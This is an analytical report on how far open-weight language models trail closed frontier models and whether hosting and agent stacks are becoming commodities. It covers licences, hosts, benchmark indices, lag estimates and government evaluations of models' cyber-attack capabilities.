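# Open-weight models catching up with the frontier, and the commoditisation of agent stacks

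## What are open-weight models and agent stacks, and what would it mean for them to become commodities?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People can use a closed model only through its developer's products, interface or chosen partners. The best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on closed models. Since 2023, a growing number of developers have published their models' parameters, and the strongest open-weight models now come mostly from China.

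Companies use both kinds to run agents, which work through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results, whereas a chatbot answers and stops. An agent stack is the model plus the other software and hardware an agent needs. Commoditisation happens when rival products become close substitutes and their prices fall towards the cost of supply. If models are becoming commodities, their developers will struggle to earn back what training costs, and many more organisations will be able to use strong AI on their own terms. If they aren't, a few companies will keep pricing power and control over the technology.

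### What a download permits

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a fairly short program for multiplying them. Training sets the weights through a long series of small adjustments that make the model better at predicting text and, later, at completing tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even when heavily compressed to half a byte each, the parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, so in practice running the model requires owning or renting a good deal of data-centre hardware. Smaller open-weight models fit on a laptop or a phone.

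Anyone who has the file can run the model privately, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), alter it and pass it on. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that the developer cannot recall a published model and that users can strip out its safeguards cheaply.

Customers who use a model through an application programming interface (API) send text to the developer's servers and get text back, but never receive a copy of the model. The developer can log the text, refuse a request, change the model or withdraw it.

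K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model until Moonshot released its weights. The company began selling it through its apps and API on 23 October, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot also cut hacking data before releasing the weights. That precaution makes more sense for downloadable weights than for an API, where the company could have tightened its filters later.

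Open-weight models are released under licences. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture, Lambert (2026) divides these into permissive licences, such as the MIT licence on DeepSeek's models, and custom licences with conditions. The most important condition here is the revenue gate. Under the licence for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million. Lambert adds that courts have tested few of these terms.

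### Open weights and open source

People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. In ordinary software, open source means that the programmer publishes the source code, the form in which another programmer would want to change it. A model's weights are not an obvious equivalent, because nobody edits 2.8 trillion numbers by hand. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, had to work out what the equivalent was because nobody had a clear answer, as it recounts in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*.

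Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". The last is a description of where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can get those that are obtainable. It must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but the developer doesn't have to publish every document in the training set.

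Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe. Lambert lists some fully open models, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the community project Marin. He considers Nvidia's Nemotron partly open, with much of its data published but not all. An approved licence doesn't by itself mean that a model meets the AI definition. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry such a licence, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026).

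This difference matters for commoditisation because open weights spread the supply of an existing model much further than the ability to make the next one. A company with the weights can sell access to Kimi K3 without the recipe, but it would badly need the recipe to build Kimi K4.

### Tokens, benchmarks and time horizons

Running a trained model is called inference, and sellers charge for it by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a profile by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, estimates that a million tokens fill roughly 1,500 A4 pages. Sellers price input and output separately. K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) points out that this was the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Input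 that the servers have recently processed and kept in a cache costs 90% less.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, gives a model jobs to do at a computer's command line and checks the outcome with tests written for each job. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro. It matters who ran the benchmark, with what settings and inside what software, and developers run many benchmarks on their own models. Any one benchmark is narrow, so Artificial Analysis averages ten into a single index, and other groups have their own indices.

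Percentage scores on tests are hard to relate to work, so the evaluator METR instead reports a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Mozilla gives a horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person twelve hours, not that it can be trusted alone for that long. The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. A comment under *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites METR's measurements of an older open-weight model, Kimi K2, from November 2025, which were 58 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%.

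### One bug fix, layer by layer

Suppose a programmer finds that a shop's website rejects customers born on 29 February, and tells an agent to fix it.

The programmer types the complaint into an application, which may be a window in a code editor or a bare terminal. The harness, which runs behind the application, is the software that turns a model into an agent. *Agent harnesses*, a handbook page from the AI infrastructure company Modular, gives the usual definition of an agent as a model plus a harness. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each include both the application and the harness. OpenCode and Cline are open-source alternatives, and some developers of open-weight models have their own, such as Moonshot's Kimi Code.

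The harness sends the model a first message containing its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the complaint. The model can only return text, so it can't open a file itself. It returns a request to search the repository (the project's folder of code) for the code that handles dates. The harness checks that the request is permitted, runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model requests an edit, then a run of the tests. Two tests fail, so it requests another edit. This time they pass, and the harness stops and shows the programmer the changes.

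Some of those tools, such as the company's bug tracker, are outside the repository. The tool-connection layer links the agent to them, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free shared standard. Much of the stack at this level is also free. AAIF, the Linux Foundation's body for agent software, tracks 116 open-source projects, which it sorts into five layers of its own.

Each call to the model may also pass through a router, a service that picks a model and a seller for the request. The best known is OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe agreed to buy in August 2026. The call then reaches a host, a company that runs models on its own hardware and sells access. For an open-weight model, the host could be Fireworks, Together AI, Baseten, Amazon's Bedrock service or the developer itself. Hosts run the weights with serving software such as vLLM and SGLang, which are free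 and widely used, on chips from Nvidia or, for K3.1 Pro, also from Huawei. For a closed model, the host is the developer or a partner it has chosen. The model is the bottom layer of the stack and comes from Moonshot, Anthropic or one of their rivals.

Each call in the loop resends the conversation so far, which adds to the bill. If a fix takes thirty calls and the conversation averages 50,000 tokens, the programmer pays for 1.5 million tokens of input, even if the fix changes perhaps four lines of code. That input costs $3 at K3.1 Pro's price, or about 30 cents if nearly all of it comes from the cache. A host that caches badly can therefore cost several times as much as another with the same price list.

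A model from one developer can run in another developer's harness. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, ran an open-weight model in a closed-model developer's harness. Modular warns that not every pairing works, because the message formats have to match and the model has to use tools in the way the harness was designed for.

### Three tests for a commodity

A product is a commodity to the extent that buyers treat rival versions as close substitutes, can switch between them easily, and pay a price near what it costs to supply. These conditions tend to occur together, because a seller who charges well above cost loses customers who can switch to a rival, but a market can meet one condition without meeting another.

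Open weights bring the hosting layer closer to passing all three. Any number of companies can sell the same model, and none of them has to recover the cost of training it. In spring 2026 fifteen hosts offered Kimi K2.5, and the five cheapest charged between $0.90 and $1.07 per million tokens, input and output blended, according to Artificial Analysis. A closed model has one seller or a few authorised ones, and competition from the nearest rival model limits how far above the cost of serving they can price it. Revenue gates make an open-weight model somewhat more like a closed one, because a large host has to reach an agreement with the developer.

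Switching models can be very easy. Willison tried K3.1 Pro on launch day with an existing command-line tool, and had to supply only a new web address, a key and a model name because Moonshot's API follows OpenAI's format. But not every host supports every format. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosted open-weight models in late 2025, mostly as customers in China used them, and tested eighteen hosts for compatibility. On average, 12.2 of them offered a given model in OpenAI's format and only 3.6 in Anthropic's, so a harness built for Anthropic's format worked with far fewer hosts. Old models also kept their users after better versions appeared. A snapshot of traffic can't prove why, but the likely reason is that companies had already tuned and tested their products around the old models and would have to repeat that work to switch, even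 with a shared format.

Whether prices are close to costs is the hardest of the tests to check from outside. Li and colleagues found that most list prices were within 5% of the developer's own. Either competition or hosts copying the official price could produce this pattern. There seems to have been some room for lower prices, since choosing among hosts for about 1.5 million requests to one Qwen model cut the bill from 7,355 yuan at the official price to 4,577, a saving of 37.8%. The researchers declare a conflict of interest because they work for a company that runs a router, and their calculation ignores any differences in answer quality.

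### The same weights, a different service

That omission matters, because identical weights do not guarantee an identical product. For November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares eleven hosts of one model:

| Measure | Range across eleven hosts |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy, as a share of a reference endpoint | 95% to 101% |
| Wait for the first word of the answer | 18 to 48 seconds |
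| Requests that failed | 0% to 8.8% |
| Longest input accepted | 205,000 or 1 million tokens |

The accuracy figures are close, and part of the spread must be noise, because a host running the same weights can't really be better than the reference. The figures in the other rows are far apart. Moonshot itself was the slowest host and had the most failures.

Some differences come from hardware and spare capacity, and others from mistakes. In August 2025 Microsoft's Azure scored poorly with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b because, according to Willison, it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Moonshot AI found that such discrepancies were widespread among hosts of its models. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains why it published a set of tests for them, including one for malformed tool requests, since a small error early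 in an agent's run disrupts the later steps. The full check takes about fifteen hours on two eight-chip servers, so most customers won't run it.

Cheaper checks, such as a standard science quiz, may miss differences between a host's outputs and the reference. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a host's outputs drift from the reference and found little relation between that drift and scores on such a quiz. Either the drift is harmless or short questions can't detect it, which would be worrying for long agent runs.

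Some platforms also serve a different model from the one they advertise, though so far this has mostly happened with closed models. *KBF* (2026), an audit of eleven platforms that resell access, flagged 12 of 42 endpoints as inconsistent with the model they advertised. Ten of the 12 were advertised as Claude, the model for which resellers save the most by substituting a cheaper one. Every endpoint advertised as DeepSeek's open-weight V3.2 passed.

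Grading helped wheat and crude oil become commodities by letting buyers trust a shipment without inspecting it. Grading for hosted models is still rudimentary. Until it improves, hosts can charge extra for reliability and for the security certificates and data-handling terms that large customers require.

### The developers, and what remains open

The leading closed developers in late 2026 are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Moonshot leads the open-weight developers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that a closed model had reached Moonshot's level 93 days earlier. Moonshot's main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. In the United States, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab publish weights, and OpenAI and Google release smaller open-weight models alongside their closed ones.

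Eleven companies selling Kimi K3 compete with each other whether or not Kimi can replace Claude. The first question is whether it can, which depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier, on which kinds of work, and why the gap persists. The second is what agent work costs. The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished bug fix once failed attempts are included, and to whether the harness and the other layers are becoming interchangeable. The third is whether cheap, downloadable models spread AI capability across many developers, or whether it keeps concentrating in the few that can afford to train the next model.

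## How far behind are open-weight models, and how has that changed since 2023?

Raschka's figure of 93 days is how far the best open-weight model lagged behind closed models on 3 December 2026. On that day, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a gap of 31 points. Scores on this index can be compared across models from different years. Raschka calculated the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least 337, which was Claude Fable 5.1, from the start of September.

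### Why the lag depends on the day

A new closed model immediately widens the score gap but doesn't change the lag, because the date on which an earlier model reached 337 stays the same. The lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the other 29 days accumulated while no one released a better open-weight model. Counting from the start of API sales on 23 October would give 52 days instead of 64. Raschka counts from the release of the weights, which suits anyone who wants to download the model but slightly overstates how far behind Moonshot is in what it can build.

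Over a longer period, the lag repeatedly rises slowly and then drops suddenly. Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out, which Moonshot had scheduled for 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). If no other open-weight model overtook K3, the lag climbed to 194 days by 3 November and fell to 64 the next day. The average over the hundred days before the drop would be about 145 days. News stories about the gap tend to appear when a new open-weight model does, so they usually report the lag at its lowest.

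*How far behind are open models* clearly explains a second ambiguity, which is whether to measure the lag backward or forward. A backward-looking lag runs from today's best open-weight model back to the closed model that first matched it. A forward-looking lag runs from a closed model's release until an open-weight model matches it. People can calculate only the backward-looking lag today, since nobody knows when an open-weight model will reach Fable 5.2.

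The two measures can differ a lot, even for the same pair of developers. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and K3.1 Pro had passed it on the Progress Index by 4 November, so anyone who wanted open weights of that quality in June waited up to 148 days. Yet the backward-looking lag on 4 November was 64 days, because K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 and close to the newer Fable 5.1. The longer figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to wait for an open-weight equivalent of today's best model.

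### How Epoch AI calculates its estimate

Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, averages the gap over many days instead of choosing a single one. It measures models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out that most benchmarks become too easy within months or years. Few therefore cover both a model from 2023 and one from 2026, so the paper jointly estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is.

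The technique, item response theory, is familiar from school testing. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise as capability increases. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 150 then scores 50% and a model at 158 scores 69%, so the benchmark separates them well. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 190, they would score about 2% and 4%, which says very little about which is better. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that best reproduce the scores that models actually got. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, provided there is enough overlap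 to link it to the others.

Epoch's May 2026 estimate is the average of the daily lags from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the time from that date to the day in question.

"Significantly" needs a definition because ECI scores are estimates with a good deal of noise. Epoch creates bootstrap samples by drawing benchmark scores at random with replacement, so some scores appear more than once and others not at all. It refits the whole index to each sample and compares the open-weight model with each past leader within that refit. An odd sample often pushes both models' scores in the same direction, so comparing scores from different samples would exaggerate the uncertainty about which model is ahead. If the open-weight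 model scores higher than a past leader in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up with that leader.

This gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to exceed the closed model's, the average rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows where those two months come from. Epoch's table gives it an ECI score of 151.60, with an interval from 148.44 to 159.28. That is above GPT-5 (August 2025), which scores 150.00, but below Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025), which scores 153.45. By the strict rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it was released and over six by the end of Epoch's window. Under the 5% rule, it counts as matching Gemini 3 Pro, or a later model, if it outscores that model in as few as one sample in twenty.

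That is a generous standard. It makes sense for finding the latest closed model that an open-weight one *might* equal, but it can shorten the measured lag of a model with few benchmark scores, because the model's wide interval makes it easier to win 5% of the samples. Four months is better read as the low end of Epoch's estimate than as its centre.

The score gap is simpler to calculate, since Epoch just subtracts one leading score from the other each day and averages the differences. The average was 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The units are arbitrary, but Epoch AI noted when it launched the index that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held in 2026, 8 points would mean a time horizon about three times as long. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026)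 puts the doubling time for software tasks at about four months, so a threefold increase would take a little over six months. This rough conversion agrees better with the strict rule than with the lenient one.

Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks and partly because closed developers hold back some of their strongest models.

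### From GPT-4 to Amazon Ergo

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and open-weight models took more than a year to match it. In November 2024, TIME reported an Epoch study of hundreds of models released since 2018, which found that the best open models were about a year behind. Its main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

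Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind at release. Both figures can be right, because the sixteen-month lag counts forward from GPT-4, and Llama 3.1 surpassed GPT-4. In the table that Epoch AI published in October 2025, Llama 3.1 scores 128.05, well above the GPT-4 of June 2023 (122.11) and almost level with GPT-4o (128.42). OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, 71 days before Llama 3.1, which matches Raschka's figure. Much of the apparent improvement from "a year behind" in 2024 to "three months behind" in 2025 may come from this change in how the lag is measured.

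Llama 4 did not shrink the gap further, although TIME had suggested it could. When it was released in April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.52 on the index, below the 136.16 of a DeepSeek-V3 update released twelve days earlier. DeepSeek had already released R1, the first widely noticed open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI had shown the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, 130 days before R1 by Raschka's count.

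From January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch found an average lag of three months and a score gap of around 7 points. It describes the 2026 figures of four months and 8 points as slightly larger. The difference is weak evidence that the gap has grown, because the first average covers almost three years, during which the lag swung widely, and the second covers five months. The ECI scores have also changed, so a point in the earlier estimate doesn't mean quite the same as a point in the later one. In October 2025 Epoch illustrated a 7-point gap with the step from o3 to GPT-5, but in its May 2026 table that step is under 3 points.

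Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, prompting headlines about the end of the American lead. Axios reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in front-end coding tests. Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort from estimates that their lead was six to twelve months. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, scaling01 counted 30 wins for K3 over Claude Opus 4.8, 19 over GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Fable 5. Two dozen of the benchmarks tested vision or agent work, and none tested long documents or serious mathematics, so the results couldn't support a claim about general ability.

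Raschka's 95-day gap for K3 is close to Epoch's three-month average. It runs from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, to 27 July. On this measure, K3 had caught up with the previous generation of closed models but not with the newest ones.

The most recent entry is Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on 1 December 2026. It scored 323 on the Progress Index and was 175 days behind the frontier at release, roughly level with Fable 5. Ergo is the best American open-weight model by this measure, but it trails the best Chinese one by about three months. A buyer who can't use Chinese models, perhaps because of a government contract, therefore faces a lag of six months rather than three.

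### One model, several lags

Most of the figures so far come from two indexes, the ECI and the Progress Index. Both are item response theory estimates, as Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* explains. Artificial Analysis' better-known Intelligence Index is a weighted average of selected benchmarks and often gives a very different lag.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index to trace every open-weight model that had beaten all its open-weight predecessors. There were 23 of them by 17 June 2026. The widest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time of the snapshot, was 3.4 months behind. This looks like rapid convergence.

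But Epoch's scores put DeepSeek-V3 much closer to the frontier. The first closed models to score above its 132.34 points were o1-preview and o1-mini, which came out only three and a half months before it. The estimates disagree partly because yaroslavvb applied an index made for 2026 models to models from 2023 and 2024. Old models score close to zero on such hard benchmarks, and yaroslavvb warns that their ranking is noisy.

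The low point is just as doubtful. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading American models. It used nine benchmarks in five fields. DeepSeek could not have trained on two of them because their questions were not public.

About a day after Kimi K3 launched, scaling01 compared its scores with those of earlier models. On the Intelligence Index, K3 fell between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old. Its preliminary ECI score of 155.53 put it between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, which were 161 and 133 days old. Reporting the models on either side is sensible because models come out at intervals and rarely have identical scores.

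| Open-weight model | Measure | Estimated lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb | 9.8 months |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | ECI, from the October 2025 scores of Epoch AI | 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, CAISI | about 8 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Intelligence Index, scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
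| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Progress Index, Raschka | 3.1 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Preliminary ECI, scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

For each of these models, the measured lag varies by a factor of about three depending on the index used. That is more than the lag has changed between most pairs of releases since 2024. A claim that open-weight models have gained or lost a month therefore means little unless both measurements use the same index, and preferably the same version of it.

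scaling01 prefers the ECI for general ability and treats the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness, since agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight. That seems a fair division. A company that mostly wants short coding jobs done may find the smaller lag closer to its own experience. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to any single number, because it hides which abilities the models share and which they don't.

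### What voters on Arena prefer

The longest series of score gaps comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the gap between the top closed and top open-weight model on three dates.

In May 2023 GPT-4 led the open-weight Vicuna-13B by 174 points. By August 2024 Llama 3.1 405B had narrowed the gap to 7 points. The gap widened again when closed models such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived, and in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led GLM-5 by 49 points, 1,503 to 1,454.

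Stanford HAI also expresses these gaps as percentages, and gives the last one as 3.4% in one place and 3.3% in another, probably because it used different denominators. Neither percentage means much, because the zero on a chess-style scale is arbitrary. Converting the points into votes is more useful. Under the standard chess rating formula, a lead of 174 points means that voters prefer the stronger model about 73% of the time, and a lead of 7 points means 51%. At the March 2026 gap of 49 points, the top closed model would have won about 57% of votes against the top open-weight one, which would have won about 43%.

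The same chapter's comparison of countries shows another low point. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, had 1,400 points, and the leading American model, the closed o1, had 1,405. That gap of about 5 points was even smaller than the one in August 2024. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed at least twice, and a new kind of closed model widened it in between.

Arena ratings have their own problems. According to research cited by Stanford HAI, developers can test several private variants on the site, and training on Arena conversations improves a model's rating there. People also vote for answers they like at first reading, and they can't easily judge whether forty steps of agent work were correct. The ratings are decent evidence about chat, but they may badly understate differences in agent work.

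### Does each new kind of model reopen the gap?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, offers a theory that includes the dips. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling from 2022 to 2024, then reasoning, then agents. In their account, a closed developer jumps ahead at the start of each era by finding something that works, and the others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. The analysts conclude that in each era open-weight models take half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the era's first closed model.

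Their measurements are more careful than most. They argue that no benchmark stays informative across eras, because developers train towards it until every good model scores highly and people lose interest. So they chose a separate set of benchmarks for each era. For the early scaling era, they compared Llama 2 70B with GPT-3.5 Turbo on school-level word problems, short programming exercises, trivia and multiple-choice questions. They ran most of the tests themselves, using the serving software, hardware and settings that people would have used when each open-weight model came out, so that old models didn't benefit from later fixes.

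Three eras give only two ratios, and two halvings are weak evidence of a regular pattern. The result also depends on which model and benchmarks are chosen to mark the start of each era, and the analysts admit that personal taste influenced their choice of benchmarks.

Other figures support the first step better than the second. Llama 3.1 took about 16 months to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek-R1 took a little over four to match o1-preview, so the lag more than halved. scaling01 places the turning point for agents at Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. It scores 149.89 on the ECI, and the first open-weight model in Epoch's May table to clearly beat that was Kimi K2.6, just under five months later. By this rough check, catching up took about as long in the third era as in the second. But the ECI covers much more than agent work, so open-weight models could easily have caught up faster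 or slower in that area.

Even if the halving is real, open-weight models may not be getting closer to the frontier. SemiAnalysis measures how long they take to match the first closed model of an era. Their lag behind the current leader depends on how quickly closed developers release better models in the meantime. If those developers also speed up, catch-up times can shrink while the lag stays the same.

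The theory gives a good reason not to fit one straight line through the whole period. Lambert similarly estimates that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months, and finds that measurement improves the longer one style of model lasts. This implies that estimates of the lag are least reliable just after a shift, when the lag is also likely to be growing.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

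By mid-2026, many people nevertheless expected the lag to keep shrinking in a straight line. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the line of best fit on a popular chart of the lag on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and the extended line reached zero on 3 December 2026.

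The forecast was a joke meant to make a point. When Dborin repeated the calculation for all 18 measures available from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other measures it had grown moderately.

This explains much of the popular chart. The Intelligence Index gives much of its weight to coding and agent tasks, so when open-weight models catch up quickly in coding, the gap on the whole index narrows too. The chart showed the index accurately, but it gave little information about abilities that the index weights lightly or leaves out.

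Raschka published his article on 3 December itself, apparently by coincidence, since he says the day's cryptography announcements made him curious about the gap. He found a lag of 93 days and a clear lead for Fable 5.2. No developer released a frontier open-weight model to meet the deadline.

This doesn't strictly test Dborin's line, because Raschka used the Progress Index. He chose it because the evaluations in the Intelligence Index change between versions. By late 2026 the Intelligence Index had reached version 5.0, which according to Raschka gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the total each. A proper test would score December's models on the Intelligence Index as it stood in June. A zero lag on that test is conceivable but would be surprising, given that a broader measure from the same company showed a gap of 31 points.

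The forecast's method was weak, because any falling straight line eventually reaches zero, whatever is causing the fall. A month later, scaling01 fitted an S-shaped curve to the Intelligence Index, since its scores can't exceed 100, and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. The two forecasts from that index were a year apart, and the trend lines for the ECI never crossed. The ceiling at 100 might by itself make the leaders appear to slow down. But when scaling01 corrected for that, Moonshot and Z.ai had still improved faster at their peak than the American developers, so they do seem to have gained ground on whatever the Intelligence Index measures.

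The trend also depends on the starting point. On yaroslavvb's chart, the lag has mostly fallen since DeepSeek-V3. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, finds that the lag was smallest around DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. R1 came out 25 days after V3, so two analysts starting in the same winter could report opposite trends. The post covers 17 benchmarks and about 110 cases in which an open-weight model passed a closed model's earlier score. Its latest estimates of the lag were four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Some of the older scores came from the developers themselves, and an AI model made many of the decisions about which cases to include, though the human authors sometimes overruled it. Still, the lag grew on both the public and private benchmarks, which have no tests in common.

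Open-weight models caught up a lot between 2023 and early 2025, especially in chat, and again in coding during 2025 and 2026. On the broader indexes, however, the best of them have been roughly two to five months behind since mid-2024, with no consistent trend, so it is hard to describe the overall pattern as steady convergence.

Even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind, the gap in what they can do can grow. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, a model four months behind the leader can always handle tasks half as long. When the leader can handle 12-hour tasks, the follower can handle six-hour tasks. Eight months later the figures are 48 and 24 hours, so the gap has grown from six hours to 24.

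## On which kinds of work are open-weight models furthest behind?

Open-weight models are about four months behind on a broad index, but they can be much further behind on some kinds of work. The best evidence comes from computer security, where British and American government institutes have given open-weight and closed models the same tests. The tests range from short exercises to tasks that would take an expert days.

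### Hacking exercises and a simulated network

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the institute's first public estimate of the lag. It covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering. It graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which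 came out four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test, The Last Ones, used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model for hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore at least seven months, closer to the eight months that CAISI estimated in May for its general ability.

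AISI sums this up as a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten it measured in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Open-weight models therefore seem to have been catching up at hacking, while the general lag measured by Epoch stayed flat or grew slightly.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has many fewer simulated networks than tasks. When a run stalls, it is also unclear whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long job. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which were also much cheaper to run. It warns against extending the results to other abilities.

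### Kimi K3 and its successor

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

Small differences in reliability compound over 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a model would need to succeed at 93% of steps to finish one run in ten, and at nearly 99% to finish seven in ten. This is only an illustration, since real runs allow second attempts and the steps are unlikely to be equally hard, but it shows how two models can perform similarly on single exercises and very differently on a complete attack.

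In July, K3 was more than eleven steps behind the leaders but at most a little over five months behind them. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on the same network. The gap in steps was so large largely because closed models had improved abruptly in April, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

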